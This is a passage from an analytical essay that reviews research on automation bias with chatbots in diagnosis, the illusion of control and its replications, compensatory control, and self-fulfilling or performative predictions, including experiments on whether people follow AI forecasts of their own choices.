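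A commission error requires available information that contradicts the system, which also limits how far premise 3 applies to forecasts. When the man with the DNA test accepts a wrong figure, he makes a commission error only if he ignores contradicting evidence available to him, such as his family history or his doctor's opinion. Otherwise he has followed the only evidence he had.

### Physicians and medical students with a chatbot

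Unlike Skitka's aid, a chatbot can explain its advice, and the explanation can be convincing even when the advice is wrong. Checking the advice usually takes more than a glance at a gauge. A doctor, for instance, has to compare a suggested diagnosis with the patient's symptoms and test results.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial they ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside conventional sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six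 patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

Three physicians who did not know the participants' groups scored each answer on the possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, while those who received some faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so the average effect on the cases with faulty advice was probably about twice as large, or 28 points, assuming the errors did not affect the other diagnoses.

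The average score for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis also fell, from 90.5% to 76.1%. These scores include partial credit. The trial's registry entry on MedPath shows that the best diagnosis earned 18 points and a clinically reasonable alternative earned 9, so some of the physicians who lost points may have given a defensible answer.

The trial shows that physicians did not reliably catch the errors, even after training. It provides weaker evidence that faulty advice made them perform worse than they would have alone, because no group worked without AI. Most of the gap between the groups came from the benefit of good advice if physicians working alone would have scored 75%, but all of it came from the harm of faulty advice if they would have scored 85%. Skitka could separate the benefit from the harm because half of the students in the first experiment had no aid.

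Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, compared the diagnoses of 185 second-year medical students before and after they used a chatbot. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then received a case to diagnose. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted the chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. The students who did worst at first gained the most.

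Students whose accuracy had improved and students whose accuracy had worsened both rated the AI as having influenced their reasoning more than students whose accuracy had not changed did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not seem able to distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because a student who changed her ranking after reading the chatbot's answer could truthfully call it influential whether or not the change was an improvement. To test this directly, the researchers would have had to ask students whether they thought the AI had made their ranking better or worse.

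The 26 students who got worse are better evidence of automation bias, since each had given a more accurate ranking before consulting the chatbot. However, some might have changed their minds anyway, and no group ranked the diagnoses a second time without AI for comparison. A second attempt would also tend to favour students who had started badly, because they had the most room to improve. Still, consulting the chatbot looks like a reasonable choice for a student who could not judge its answer, since 71% of those whose accuracy changed did better.

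## The illusion of control

The experiments on automation bias measured what people did with a system's advice, but seldom whether following it made them feel in control. Premise 4 of Nowotny's argument is that it does. This could mean that people believe they can influence chance, like a gambler who blows on her dice. It could also mean that they feel in command of their future because they know what to expect, as a patient with a risk score may even if he doesn't believe he can influence chance. Nowotny's argument depends more on this second meaning, but most experiments on the illusion of control have tested beliefs like the gambler's.

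### Langer's lottery tickets

Langer introduced the illusion of control, an unduly high expectation of personal success, in a 1975 paper with six experiments. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe one in which office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player. Langer let 27 people choose their card and gave 26 others a card that matched one of the chosen ones. Just before the draw, she offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

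The other experiment varied how involved people were. Each ticket had three numbers, which some people learned over successive days and others learned all at once. On the day of the draw, Langer offered to swap everyone's ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of the people who had learned their numbers over successive days, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of those who had learned them all at once. They were also more confident of winning, although learning the numbers slowly could not have improved their odds.

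Langer argued that people confuse chance with skill when a game of chance has features they associate with skill, such as choice, involvement, competition and familiarity. On this account, the office workers who chose their cards wanted more money for them because they thought they were more likely to win. But someone who picks a card with a favourite player may just like it more. People also tend to value what they own, and someone who sells a card they chose may expect to regret it if the card wins. The asking prices are therefore weak evidence of how likely people thought they were to win.

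### Measuring real influence

To call a feeling of control an illusion, researchers need to know how much control the person really has. Psychologists measure this as contingency:

influence = chance of the outcome with the action − chance of the outcome without it

Suppose a commuter has an app that predicts traffic and recommends when to leave. Over 100 working days, she follows it on 80 and gets to work on time on 64 of them. She ignores it on the other 20 days and gets to work on time on 16. The influence she gains by following the app is

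64/80 − 16/20 = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

The app makes no difference, but she has followed it and arrived on time 64 times, which looks like an excellent record. According to Clark and Wohl, people tend to see influence where there is none when, as here, they act often and good outcomes are common. They add that instructions to think analytically reduced the illusion.

If the commuter followed the app every day, she could not calculate the second term, because she would have no days without the app. People who rely completely on a system can't tell from their own results whether it helps. They would have to compare themselves with people who don't use it. The comparison also has to be fair. If she followed the app only on days with heavy traffic, and her results were the same as on other days, the app could still have helped a great deal.

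Contingency also distinguishes a justified sense of control from a false one. Suppose 99% of families who leave town before a storm escape unharmed, compared with 90% of similar families who stay. Leaving improves a family's chances by nine percentage points, so its sense of control is justified to that extent. A family that reads the same warning, stays at home and feels safer for being informed has not improved its chances. An accurate forecast does not by itself provide control, since astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot influence it.

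The man with the DNA test may be somewhere in between. If a better diet would cut his chance of heart disease from 30 to 25 per cent, he has some control over it, and he is under an illusion only if he thinks his diet can lower the risk by more than those five percentage points.

### Attempts to repeat Langer's results

In 1995 Anton Kühberger and colleagues ran four experiments to replicate Langer's finding about choice and a similar later result, and none succeeded. They suspected that the published successes might be a few positive results among many unreported failures. Robert Ladouceur's team had also struggled to reproduce Langer's effects with coin tosses and dice.

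Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), who expected the effect of choice to be robust, ran the largest test, with 17 preregistered experiments and 10,825 participants. In one experiment, people received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from one to six. They bet 21 cents on average whether they chose their number or received a random one. In the first seven experiments, all lotteries, choosing never made people reliably more confident or more willing to bet.

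Klusowski and colleagues also checked that bets could reveal an effect of choice. When the six numbers had different chances of winning, so that choosing gave people real control, those who could choose bet 25 cents, compared with 20 cents for those who could not. When every number had the same chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

In several later experiments, choice did seem to have an effect. People saw identical boxes, one of which contained a prize, and estimated the chance that their own box held it. With three boxes, the average estimate was 35.6% among people who had chosen their box and 32.1% among those who had not.

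But a difference like this can arise without choice changing anyone's mind. Suppose 75 people in 100 think the boxes are equally likely to win, while the other 25 each think one particular box has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each. If everyone chooses, those 25 people take their favourite, and the average estimate for people's own boxes is

(75 × 33.3% + 25 × 50%) ÷ 100 = 37.5%.

If a computer hands out the boxes at random, only about a third of those 25 people get their favourite, and the average is 33.3%.

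The last two experiments tested this explanation by asking some people for their estimates before they had a box. About 30% of them already gave the boxes unequal chances, although they had been told that the chances were equal. People's estimates for their favourite box were no higher after choosing than before. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people. Unequal estimates came from 22.0% of those who had chosen a box, 22.2% of those who had received one at random, and 20.7% of those who did not yet have one.

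Monson and colleagues also measured passive superstition, the belief that forces such as fate or the stars determine what happens. People who scored higher on it were more likely to give unequal estimates. This is closer to Nowotny's comparison of algorithms with divination than to Langer's account, because someone who believes in fate may think an outcome can be foreseen without thinking they can influence it.

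Clark and Wohl accept that choosing alone changes very little, but they question whether Klusowski and colleagues tested a fair version of Langer's idea. Lottery players often pick family birthdays because they already consider those numbers special, so their choice expresses a belief that the lottery involves more than chance. Klusowski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test involvement, competition or familiarity, so their results do not contradict the finding that 64% of the more involved group kept their tickets.

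There is also good evidence that some gamblers have such beliefs. When researchers asked experienced gamblers to think aloud while playing a slot machine or roulette, most of what they said about the game was irrational or mistaken. In questionnaire studies, people with gambling problems report believing more strongly that they can control the outcome.

Another of Langer's findings has held up better. In 1975 Langer and Jane Roth found that people who guessed coin tosses correctly early on came to think they were good at it. *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (Eben et al., 2023) repeated the experiment online with 289 people. Those with more early wins rated their ability to predict the coin higher than those with more early losses or a random sequence. The largest difference was about half a standard deviation, smaller than in the original experiment.

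Early luck could mislead users of a forecasting system in the same way. If 3,200 people try a system whose yes-or-no forecasts are no better than coin tosses, about 100 of them will see it get the first five right. However, Eben's participants were judging their own ability to predict, and they might be less impressed by a machine's early run of correct forecasts.

### Feeling in control because the future is predictable

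In 1982 the psychologists Fred Rothbaum, John Weisz and Samuel Snyder distinguished between primary control, which means changing a situation, and secondary control, which means adjusting oneself to it. In predictive control, one kind of secondary control, people who cannot change events try to foresee them. Nowotny's claim that even a bad forecast brings relief is closer to this idea than to Langer's definition.

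People can feel relief without feeling in control, but a false belief in control can also bring relief. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air with added carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Patients who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas felt less anxious, although the dial did nothing.

*Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition* (Greenaway, Louis and Hornsey, 2013) came closest to testing whether a predictable future makes people feel in control. Precognition is the supposed ability to see the future psychically. In the first experiment, 85 psychology students wrote about a time when they had been in control or a time when they had not. They then rated statements such as "Some psychics can accurately predict the future" from 1 to 7. Both groups leaned towards disbelief, but those who had recalled a lack of control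 gave an average rating of 2.75, compared with 2.17 for the others.

The second experiment tested the opposite direction. Some of its 53 participants read the summary of a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem that reported evidence for precognition, while the others read the summary of a rebuttal. Both groups then rated how much control they had over their lives. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 after Bem's summary and 4.75 after the rebuttal. With no neutral text for comparison, the researchers could not tell whether Bem's summary had raised people's sense of control or the rebuttal had lowered it.

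The third experiment, with 132 students, added a neutral text about monkeys and again had students recall having or lacking control:

| Average sense of control (1 to 7) | Rebuttal of precognition | Neutral text | Evidence for precognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| After recalling a lack of control | 5.19 | 5.21 | 5.76 |
| After recalling being in control | 5.36 | 5.49 | 5.18 |

Among students who had recalled a lack of control, those who read that precognition exists felt more in control than those who read either of the other texts. The text made no reliable difference among students who had recalled being in control. Greenaway and colleagues conclude that believing the future is predictable restores people's sense of control when they have lost it.

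This result fits premise 4, but the evidence is fragile. The p-values for the main results were 0.029, 0.046 and 0.036, all just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Real effects usually produce a wider spread, including some much smaller values. The students who read the neutral text did not feel reliably less in control after recalling a lack of control, so it is unclear whether they had lost any sense of control for the belief to restore. The students also received no forecast. They read that people can foresee the future, and may have imagined having that power themselves, which would be far more useful than a risk score.

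In the first experiment, Greenaway and colleagues also varied how threatening the global financial crisis seemed, but this had no detectable effect on belief in precognition. Only recalling a lack of control had a detectable effect.

### What people do when they lose control

Greenaway's experiments are part of a larger body of research on compensatory control, the theory that people who feel they lack control over their lives compensate by believing more strongly in an outside source of order, such as God, the government or a pattern in events. If predictive systems can serve the same purpose, people who feel they lack control should rely on them more. That would give Nowotny's argument a link between feeling helpless and trusting forecasts.

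The best-known evidence comes from six small experiments in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008). In one, some participants received random feedback on a task, so nothing they tried improved their results, while others received no feedback. Participants then looked at 12 grainy pictures from which the researchers had removed any image. Those given random feedback reported seeing something in 5.2 of the pictures on average, compared with 3.5 for those given none (p = 0.09).

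Another of these experiments is more relevant to threat. All 25 participants recalled a threatening event, but some had control in theirs and others did not. Those who had lacked control saw images in 2.9 of 10 patterns of random dots, compared with 0.9 for the others, and thought conspiracies were more likely. Whitson and Galinsky conclude that lack of control, and not threat alone, leads people to see illusory patterns. The experiment supports the claim about control, but because everyone recalled a threat, it cannot show whether threat adds to the effect.

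Later tests have been much less favourable. *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (Van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reports seven experiments in which threatening people's sense of control had no clear effect on magical thinking, conspiracy theories, paranormal beliefs or the tendency to detect living things that are not there. The paper also reanalyses earlier studies and finds strong signs that journals had favoured positive results. Correcting for this reduced the average correlation between loss of control and the search for order from 0.26 to about 0.19.

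A finding about belief in God also failed to replicate. In the original 2008 experiment, threatening people's sense of control strengthened their belief in a controlling God, but each group had only about nine people. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States (*Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, 2019), and found moderate to strong evidence that there was no effect in either country. Among the Americans, but not the Dutch, people who generally felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God. This correlation fits the theory, but could have other causes, such as poverty or upbringing.

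Perhaps the usual method is too weak. Writing about a time when one lacked control is mild compared with losing a job or falling ill, and Van Elk and Lodder doubt that such exercises change how much control people feel. The unpleasantness of the situation may also matter. In two experiments in *Lacking Control*, a 2011 follow-up to Whitson and Galinsky's work, people who lacked control saw more illusory patterns in negative circumstances but fewer images in positive ones.

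An obvious test of Nowotny's argument would be to reduce some people's sense of control and see whether they then relied more on an algorithm's forecast. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. *Resistance or compliance?* (2025), from researchers in China, comes nearest, but it examines the effects of being aware of an algorithm. Participants browsed reading material that the researchers presented at random. Awareness of algorithms increased participants' sense of power and of control over the information, and made them more inclined to go along with what they were shown, especially when they were browsing for a purpose.

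These participants felt more in control although no algorithm was working for them, which is close to what premise 4 describes. But they were choosing what to read, not facing an uncertain future. The researchers inferred from a statistical analysis that feeling in control led participants to comply, but people already inclined to accept the material might equally have reported feeling in control of it.

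*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) examines everyday chatbot use. Compared with people in stable circumstances, those with less stable daily lives tended to feel that AI had expanded their ability to act in more areas of life. This would fit compensatory control, but they may also have more to gain from AI. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has good reason to feel more capable after a chatbot explains a tenancy agreement. The study also found that people with little confidence in their own judgement deferred more to AI and were at greater risk of repeatedly failing at a task, even when they felt more capable overall.

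### Having a say over an algorithm

Some experiments on sham AI fit Langer's definition better than her own lottery ticket experiment does. In 2022, Thomas Kosch and colleagues had people solve word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an adaptive AI was supporting them. The puzzles were equally difficult for everyone, but those who believed they had support expected to do better and, after finishing, still thought they had. In 2024, Agnes Kloft and colleagues found that people had high expectations of a sham AI even when told it would make their performance worse.

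These people expected more success than the help they received justified. Their expectations had some basis, because confidence can lead people to try harder, and people in the second study did somewhat better when they thought an AI was present. But both studies concern people's expectations about their own performance, which effort can improve. Someone who overrates a weather app can't make its forecast more accurate by trying harder.

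A little real control can also change how people feel about a forecast. In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who had earlier documented algorithm aversion, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment they were allowed made little difference. Those who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the algorithm was better at forecasting than they were.

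If a forecast is typically wrong by 15 points and its user may adjust it by at most 2, the typical error is still 13 points even if she always adjusts it in the right direction. If people are satisfied with such a small adjustment, they may value having a say more than the improvement it brings. Slot machine makers have long exploited something similar with a button that stops the reels. The machine has already determined the result when the reels start to spin, but players who press the button before a win can feel that they caused it. Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments do not prove that participants had the same illusion, because participants could really change the forecasts, and the experiments did not show that participants overestimated the effect of their changes.

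Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, tested how much control people would give up for a better result. Each of their three experiments asked about 210 people, who were in Britain or recruited through the same online platform, to compare an algorithm with a human expert. Either adviser could leave the final decision to the participant or make it for them, and could offer a better or worse result.

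The first experiment asked people to imagine investing part of their income, with an expected return of 3% or 21%. The expected return accounted for 20 to 26% of the variation in which adviser people preferred, and having the final say accounted for only 1 to 2%. In the second experiment, participants received a real £1 to invest. The expected return mattered about as much as before, but control no longer had a detectable effect.

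The third experiment, on dating, had different results. Participants imagined that an algorithm or a human expert would choose a date for them, with 75% or 95% accuracy. Having the final say accounted for 13 to 15% of the variation in their preferences, compared with 8 to 10% for accuracy. People clearly preferred whichever one left the decision to them. On a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average was 5.6 when only the algorithm let them decide and 2.2 when only the human did.

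The financial experiments gave people a stronger reason to focus on results, because a return of 21% is seven times as large as 3%, while 95% accuracy is only about a quarter better than 75%. People also had little to fear from a bad decision with £1 at stake. They might choose differently with a retirement fund, so the experiments do not show that people are indifferent to control over their money.

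Still, the results count against one reading of premise 4. Schaap and colleagues told participants exactly when they would have no influence over a decision, and many accepted this for a better return. Like someone who hires a driver, these participants knew they were giving up control and did not need an illusion to accept it.

People may be less aware of how much they delegate to AI when nobody tells them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied people who ask chatbots for judgements on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. Like Esposito, they compare this to consulting the oracle at Delphi. They analysed about 140,000 prompts from 52 volunteers, who underestimated how often they asked for such judgements. Many volunteers were surprised and dissatisfied when they saw the analysis, and intended to ask less often. The study did not measure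 how much control the volunteers felt they had, and asking for a judgement does not mean following it. But people who underestimate how often they ask could also underestimate how much the answers influence them.

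## Predictions about people that change what they do

Premise 5 of Nowotny's argument is that predictions change behaviour and so confirm themselves. Some predictions do this, but others have no effect on what they predict, and a few prevent it. A prediction can also come true because of what other people do, as may have happened with the Austrian job-seekers' scores.

### A run on a solvent bank

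Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes an imaginary bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound, but some depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Like any bank, it has lent out or invested much of its deposits, so it cannot repay everyone at once. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and the bank fails within two days.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. For example, a false rumour that a bank is insolvent can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the bank collapse. Those who spread the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof that they were right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error". He thought self-fulfilling prophecies occur only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not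 alter its orbit.

Merton's main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists in the United States regarded black workers as strikebreakers, so they kept them out of their unions. Many of the excluded workers were unemployed after the First World War and took jobs with employers whose regular staff were on strike. As evidence that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, he noted that such strikebreaking almost disappeared in industries where unions began to admit black workers.

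In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) proposes a stricter definition. The belief must have affected the outcome, and at least some of the people involved must not realize that their belief helped to cause it. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they understand this, so Biggs does not count it. It is often hard to tell whether a belief affected the outcome. For example, a bank that fails after a run might have been insolvent anyway. Experimenters can get round this by creating the belief themselves. They can persuade a teacher that randomly chosen pupils have unusual potential, then compare those pupils' results with their classmates' at the end of the year.

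A prediction can also prevent what it predicts, as the DNA test would if the man's new diet worked. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote.

### Models that change their own data

In *Performative Prediction*, machine-learning researchers Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give Merton's idea a mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

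Developers usually look for the model with the smallest average error on past data. But if a model affects outcomes, the new data depend on which model is used. Perdomo and colleagues therefore measure each model's error on the data it produces. They call a model stable if no other model would do better on those data, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. The optimal model is the one with the smallest error when each model is measured on its own data.

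Suppose an employment service forecasts whether job-seekers will find work within six months. The job-seekers belong to two groups of equal size. If everyone received the same help, 65% of group A and 35% of group B would find work. But the service gives more help to people with higher forecasts. For each percentage point a forecast is above 50%, the person's chance of finding work rises by a quarter of a point, and for each point below 50%, it falls by the same amount.

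The service starts with forecasts of 65% and 35%, which would have been correct if nobody had acted on them. The extra help raises group A's success rate to 65 + 15/4 = 68.75%, and group B's falls to 31.25%. The service retrains its model on these results and shifts a little more help to group A, and the next results are about 69.7% and 30.3%. The process settles at 70% and 30%, because

65 + 20/4 = 70.

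The forecasts now match the results exactly, and retraining doesn't change them, so checking only their accuracy would reveal no problem. But 10 percentage points of the 40-point gap between the groups exist only because the service acted on its forecasts.

The stable model still does not have the smallest error. The table gives the error as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where finding work counts as 1 and not finding it counts as 0.

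| Forecasts for groups A and B | Share who find work | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 65% and 35% (first model) | 68.75% and 31.25% | 0.216 |
| 70% and 30% (stable) | 70% and 30% | 0.210 |
| 80% and 20% (optimal) | 72.5% and 27.5% | 0.205 |

The optimal model's forecasts are off by 7.5 points for both groups, but they shift so much help from group B to group A that individual results become easier to predict. A service that judged its models only by how well they predict individual results would have a reason to make people more predictable, even though this would harm group B. The example has the same structure as a coin-flipping problem that Perdomo and colleagues solve in general. If μ is the groups' distance from 50% without predictions (15 points here) and ε is the strength of the predictions' effect (1/4), the stable forecasts lie μ/(1 − ε) = 20 points from 50%, and the optimal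 ones lie μ/(1 − 2ε) = 30 points from it.

If the service gave extra help to people with *low* forecasts, its first forecasts would be too extreme. With retraining, they would settle at 62% and 38%, because 65 − 12/4 = 62. These forecasts would also match the results exactly, so no one can tell from perfect agreement whether a system has widened or narrowed the gap between two groups.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data. Otherwise the model may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that continuously learning algorithms also converge to stability if their average performance catches up with that of the best fixed model in hindsight. So developers can end up with a self-confirming system without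 intending to build one. Stability does not guarantee quality, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models arrive at the one with the largest error. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a form of retraining that aims for stability while protecting underrepresented groups, which might include group B.

### Giving up a sure dollar

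In the employment example, officials make the forecasts come true. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people change their own choices merely because they think an AI has predicted them. Its four preregistered online studies included 1,305 people in total.

Most of the studies used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A holds $1, and Box B holds either $3 or nothing. Participants can take both boxes or only Box B. They learn that an AI has already predicted their choice, and that Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted they would take only that box. They do not know the prediction, and nothing they do can change what is in Box B.

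| | AI predicted only Box B | AI predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more, whatever the AI predicted. The researchers had actually fixed the predictions in advance, without using an AI.

In the first study, with 200 people, 41% of those who believed an AI had predicted their choice took only Box B. When a random picker wheel supposedly determined the contents, 26% did. In the second study, with 601 people, the figures were 45% for an AI and 15% for a random generator. Some of them first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot, which asked about things like their last expensive purchase. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to end by claiming to know what the person would do next. Of these participants, 42% took only Box B, so the conversation made no detectable difference.

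Combining the two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval, 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number of people who gave it up divided by the number who did not. The share of people who gave it up was higher with the AI by a smaller factor, about 1.6 in the first study and 2.8 in the second. The studies' separate odds ratios, about 2.0 and 4.3, differ enough that 3.39 is probably an average of two different effects.

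Naito and Shirado put the average loss at 43 cents. People could earn either $4 or $1, depending on what the AI predicted, so the loss was 10.7% or 42.9% of earnings. The AI accounts for roughly 25 of the 43 cents, and the rest comes from people who would have left the dollar behind even with a random device.

### Choices as evidence of a prediction

One explanation is that participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. Let *q* be the chance that the AI is right, whichever choice a person makes. Someone who takes only Box B can then expect 3*q* dollars. Someone who takes both gets $1 for certain, plus $3 if the AI was wrong, and can expect 1 + 3(1 − *q*) = 4 − 3*q*. Taking only Box B looks better if

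3*q* > 4 − 3*q*, which means *q* > 2/3.

Naito and Shirado do not consider this reasoning irrational, even though the money is already either in the box or not when participants choose. In the second study, participants believed on average that the AI had about a 62% chance of predicting their choice. At that accuracy, taking Box B alone yields $1.86 on average and taking both boxes yields $2.14, so the average belief was too low to justify giving up the dollar.

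However, the mean does not show what each person believed. If half of the participants had thought the AI was right 50% of the time and half 75%, the mean would have been 62.5%, and the second half would have had a reason to take only Box B. But then people who took only Box B should have had more faith in the AI than those who took both, and the researchers found no significant difference. They may have missed one because they asked only how often the AI would predict the choice a person had actually made, while the calculation also depends on how well it would have predicted the other choice.

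Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how closely they link what they expect to do with what they do. A statistical model that includes this link fits the choices best. The model gives an 83% probability that the link was stronger with the AI than with the random device, which the researchers acknowledge is not decisive.

Some participants gave up the dollar out of defiance. One assumed that the AI would predict a careful choice and wrote, "I tried to do the opposite that the AI could predict." This was a poor plan because if the AI had predicted the careful choice of both boxes, Box B was empty and taking it alone would earn nothing. These participants wanted to prove the prediction wrong, so their choices are weak evidence that AI predictions constrain people's choices.

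The third study asked 303 people to imagine three situations. In one, a company has predicted whether a job applicant will attend interviews elsewhere, and makes offers only to those it expects not to. The company has already decided, but the applicant does not know the result and must choose whether to decline another company's interview. Across the three situations, people made this kind of sacrifice 26.7% of the time when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. Predictions by human experts therefore also had an effect, and it was somewhat stronger than that of AI predictions (p = 0.032).

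The comparison with no prediction is harder to interpret because, in all three situations, the version without a prediction also left out any connection between the person's behaviour and the reward. People who doubted that the company's decision was final therefore had a reason to decline the interview only in the versions with a prediction.

### Five rounds with the same predictor

The shift towards Box B does not by itself make predictions come true. In the first study, the shift would have raised the accuracy of an AI that always predicted one box from 26% to 41%, but lowered the accuracy of an AI that always predicted both boxes from 74% to 59%.

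In Naito and Shirado's fourth study, 201 people faced the same choice in each of five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. The AI always predicted one box for about half of them and both boxes for the rest. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, without any change in how it predicted. The increase came from the people for whom it always predicted both boxes. They found Box B empty every time, and by the last round only 31% of them still left the dollar behind.

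The prediction helped to fulfil itself because it determined what was in the box, and people learned to take the money that was there. Faith in AI is not needed to explain this. Naito and Shirado point out that 31% is still about twice the 15% who gave up the dollar with a random generator in the second study, and they take this as a sign that the AI's influence persists after repeated failures. This is weak evidence, because the people with the random generator played only once. The AI had also failed repeatedly only for those who kept leaving the dollar, and had been right for everyone who took both boxes.

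Participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58%, but the trend differed between groups. In the researchers' regression, estimates rose by about one point a round among people for whom the AI always predicted both boxes, and fell by about 1.3 points a round among the others. As in a small version of Merton's "reign of error", people rated the AI slightly more accurate where their own adaptation had made it look better.

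### Judging a record, and believing without one

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, studied how people interpret a predictor's record. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 810. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight successes and failures and had to decide whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Everyone saw the same sequences, but the researchers attributed them to an AI's predictions of stock prices, to a human's predictions, or to rolls of a die against a hidden threshold.

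People expected another success more often after a mostly successful sequence than after a mostly unsuccessful one. The difference was 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for the human and 30 for the die. A simple test found no reliable difference between the AI and the human, but a more detailed regression found one. Herold and colleagues conclude that people treat AI as "quasi-human".

People reacted least to the die, although its record was probably the most informative. The threshold stayed the same throughout each sequence. If all six thresholds were equally likely at first, six successes in eight rolls would make another success about 70% likely. Daily stock price movements are almost as unpredictable as coin tosses, so eight predictions reveal very little about a forecaster's skill. If people are this quick to see skill in a short record, a self-fulfilling system could easily impress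 them. But Herold and colleagues did not test this, because participants could not influence the stock prices.

People may also believe a forecast about themselves when it uses no information about them. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 238 people provide their birth details, take a personality test and play an investment game, then gave them predictions about their future investing. The predictions supposedly came from astrology, personality psychology and an AI, but the researchers had written them all in advance, without using anyone's answers.

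Positive predictions from the AI had a baseline validity rating of 5.1 out of 7 in the researchers' analysis. Ratings were 0.66 points lower for astrology and about the same for personality psychology. People who found the astrological predictions more believable also tended to believe the AI's, as Nowotny's comparison with divination would suggest. Some of this correlation may come from people who rate everything highly. The researchers found no clear sign that analytical thinkers were more sceptical.

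Participants rated negative predictions 1.19 points less valid than positive ones, whatever their source. This limits how far belief can make negative predictions self-fulfilling, because someone who dismisses a prediction of failure has less reason to give up. However, Lee and colleagues measured only what people believed, not whether they invested differently afterwards.

### When people defy a prediction

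In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) told people what an AI model predicted they would do and then recorded what they did. The 754 participants, from Britain and the United States, decided how much of 200 points, worth £2, to give to a stranger. The researchers had trained the model on about 15,700 decisions from earlier experiments. It used details such as age, income and religion to predict whether a person would give up to a quarter of the points, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. It was right 62% of the time in testing, compared with 33% for random guesses.

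People who received no prediction gave 35.8% of their points on average, and those who saw their prediction gave 31.5%. The second group did not go reliably further outside the predicted range, so much of the change seems to have happened within it. Someone who read that she would give between 51 and 100 points could give 60 instead of 100 without proving the AI wrong. She may have taken the prediction as permission to give the least that still fit it, rather than trying to defy it.

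Gorny and colleagues also used a questionnaire after the decision to measure reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that seems under threat. Among people who scored above the median, those who saw a prediction fell short of the predicted range by about 3.6 percentage points more, on average, than those who did not. Among people with lower scores, seeing a prediction made no reliable difference. Giving less also left people with more money, which may be why they defied the AI by giving less than predicted rather than more.

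The largest deviation occurred among people who never saw their prediction but were told that a human expert had tested the AI, found it unhelpful and decided not to show them its output. They fell short of the predicted range by 4.1 points more than people in the ordinary no-prediction group, although the difference was significant in only one of the researchers' two basic tests. They could not have been defying a prediction they had not seen, and Gorny and colleagues suggest that they were responding to a decision that seemed unkind.

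Gorny and colleagues also describe a 1975 experiment by Hannah and colleagues, in which choices did not affect participants' pay. Participants took a personality test and then chose between pairs of card designs. They had been told that the test could predict their choices with low, medium or high accuracy. Those told that its accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than those told it was low.

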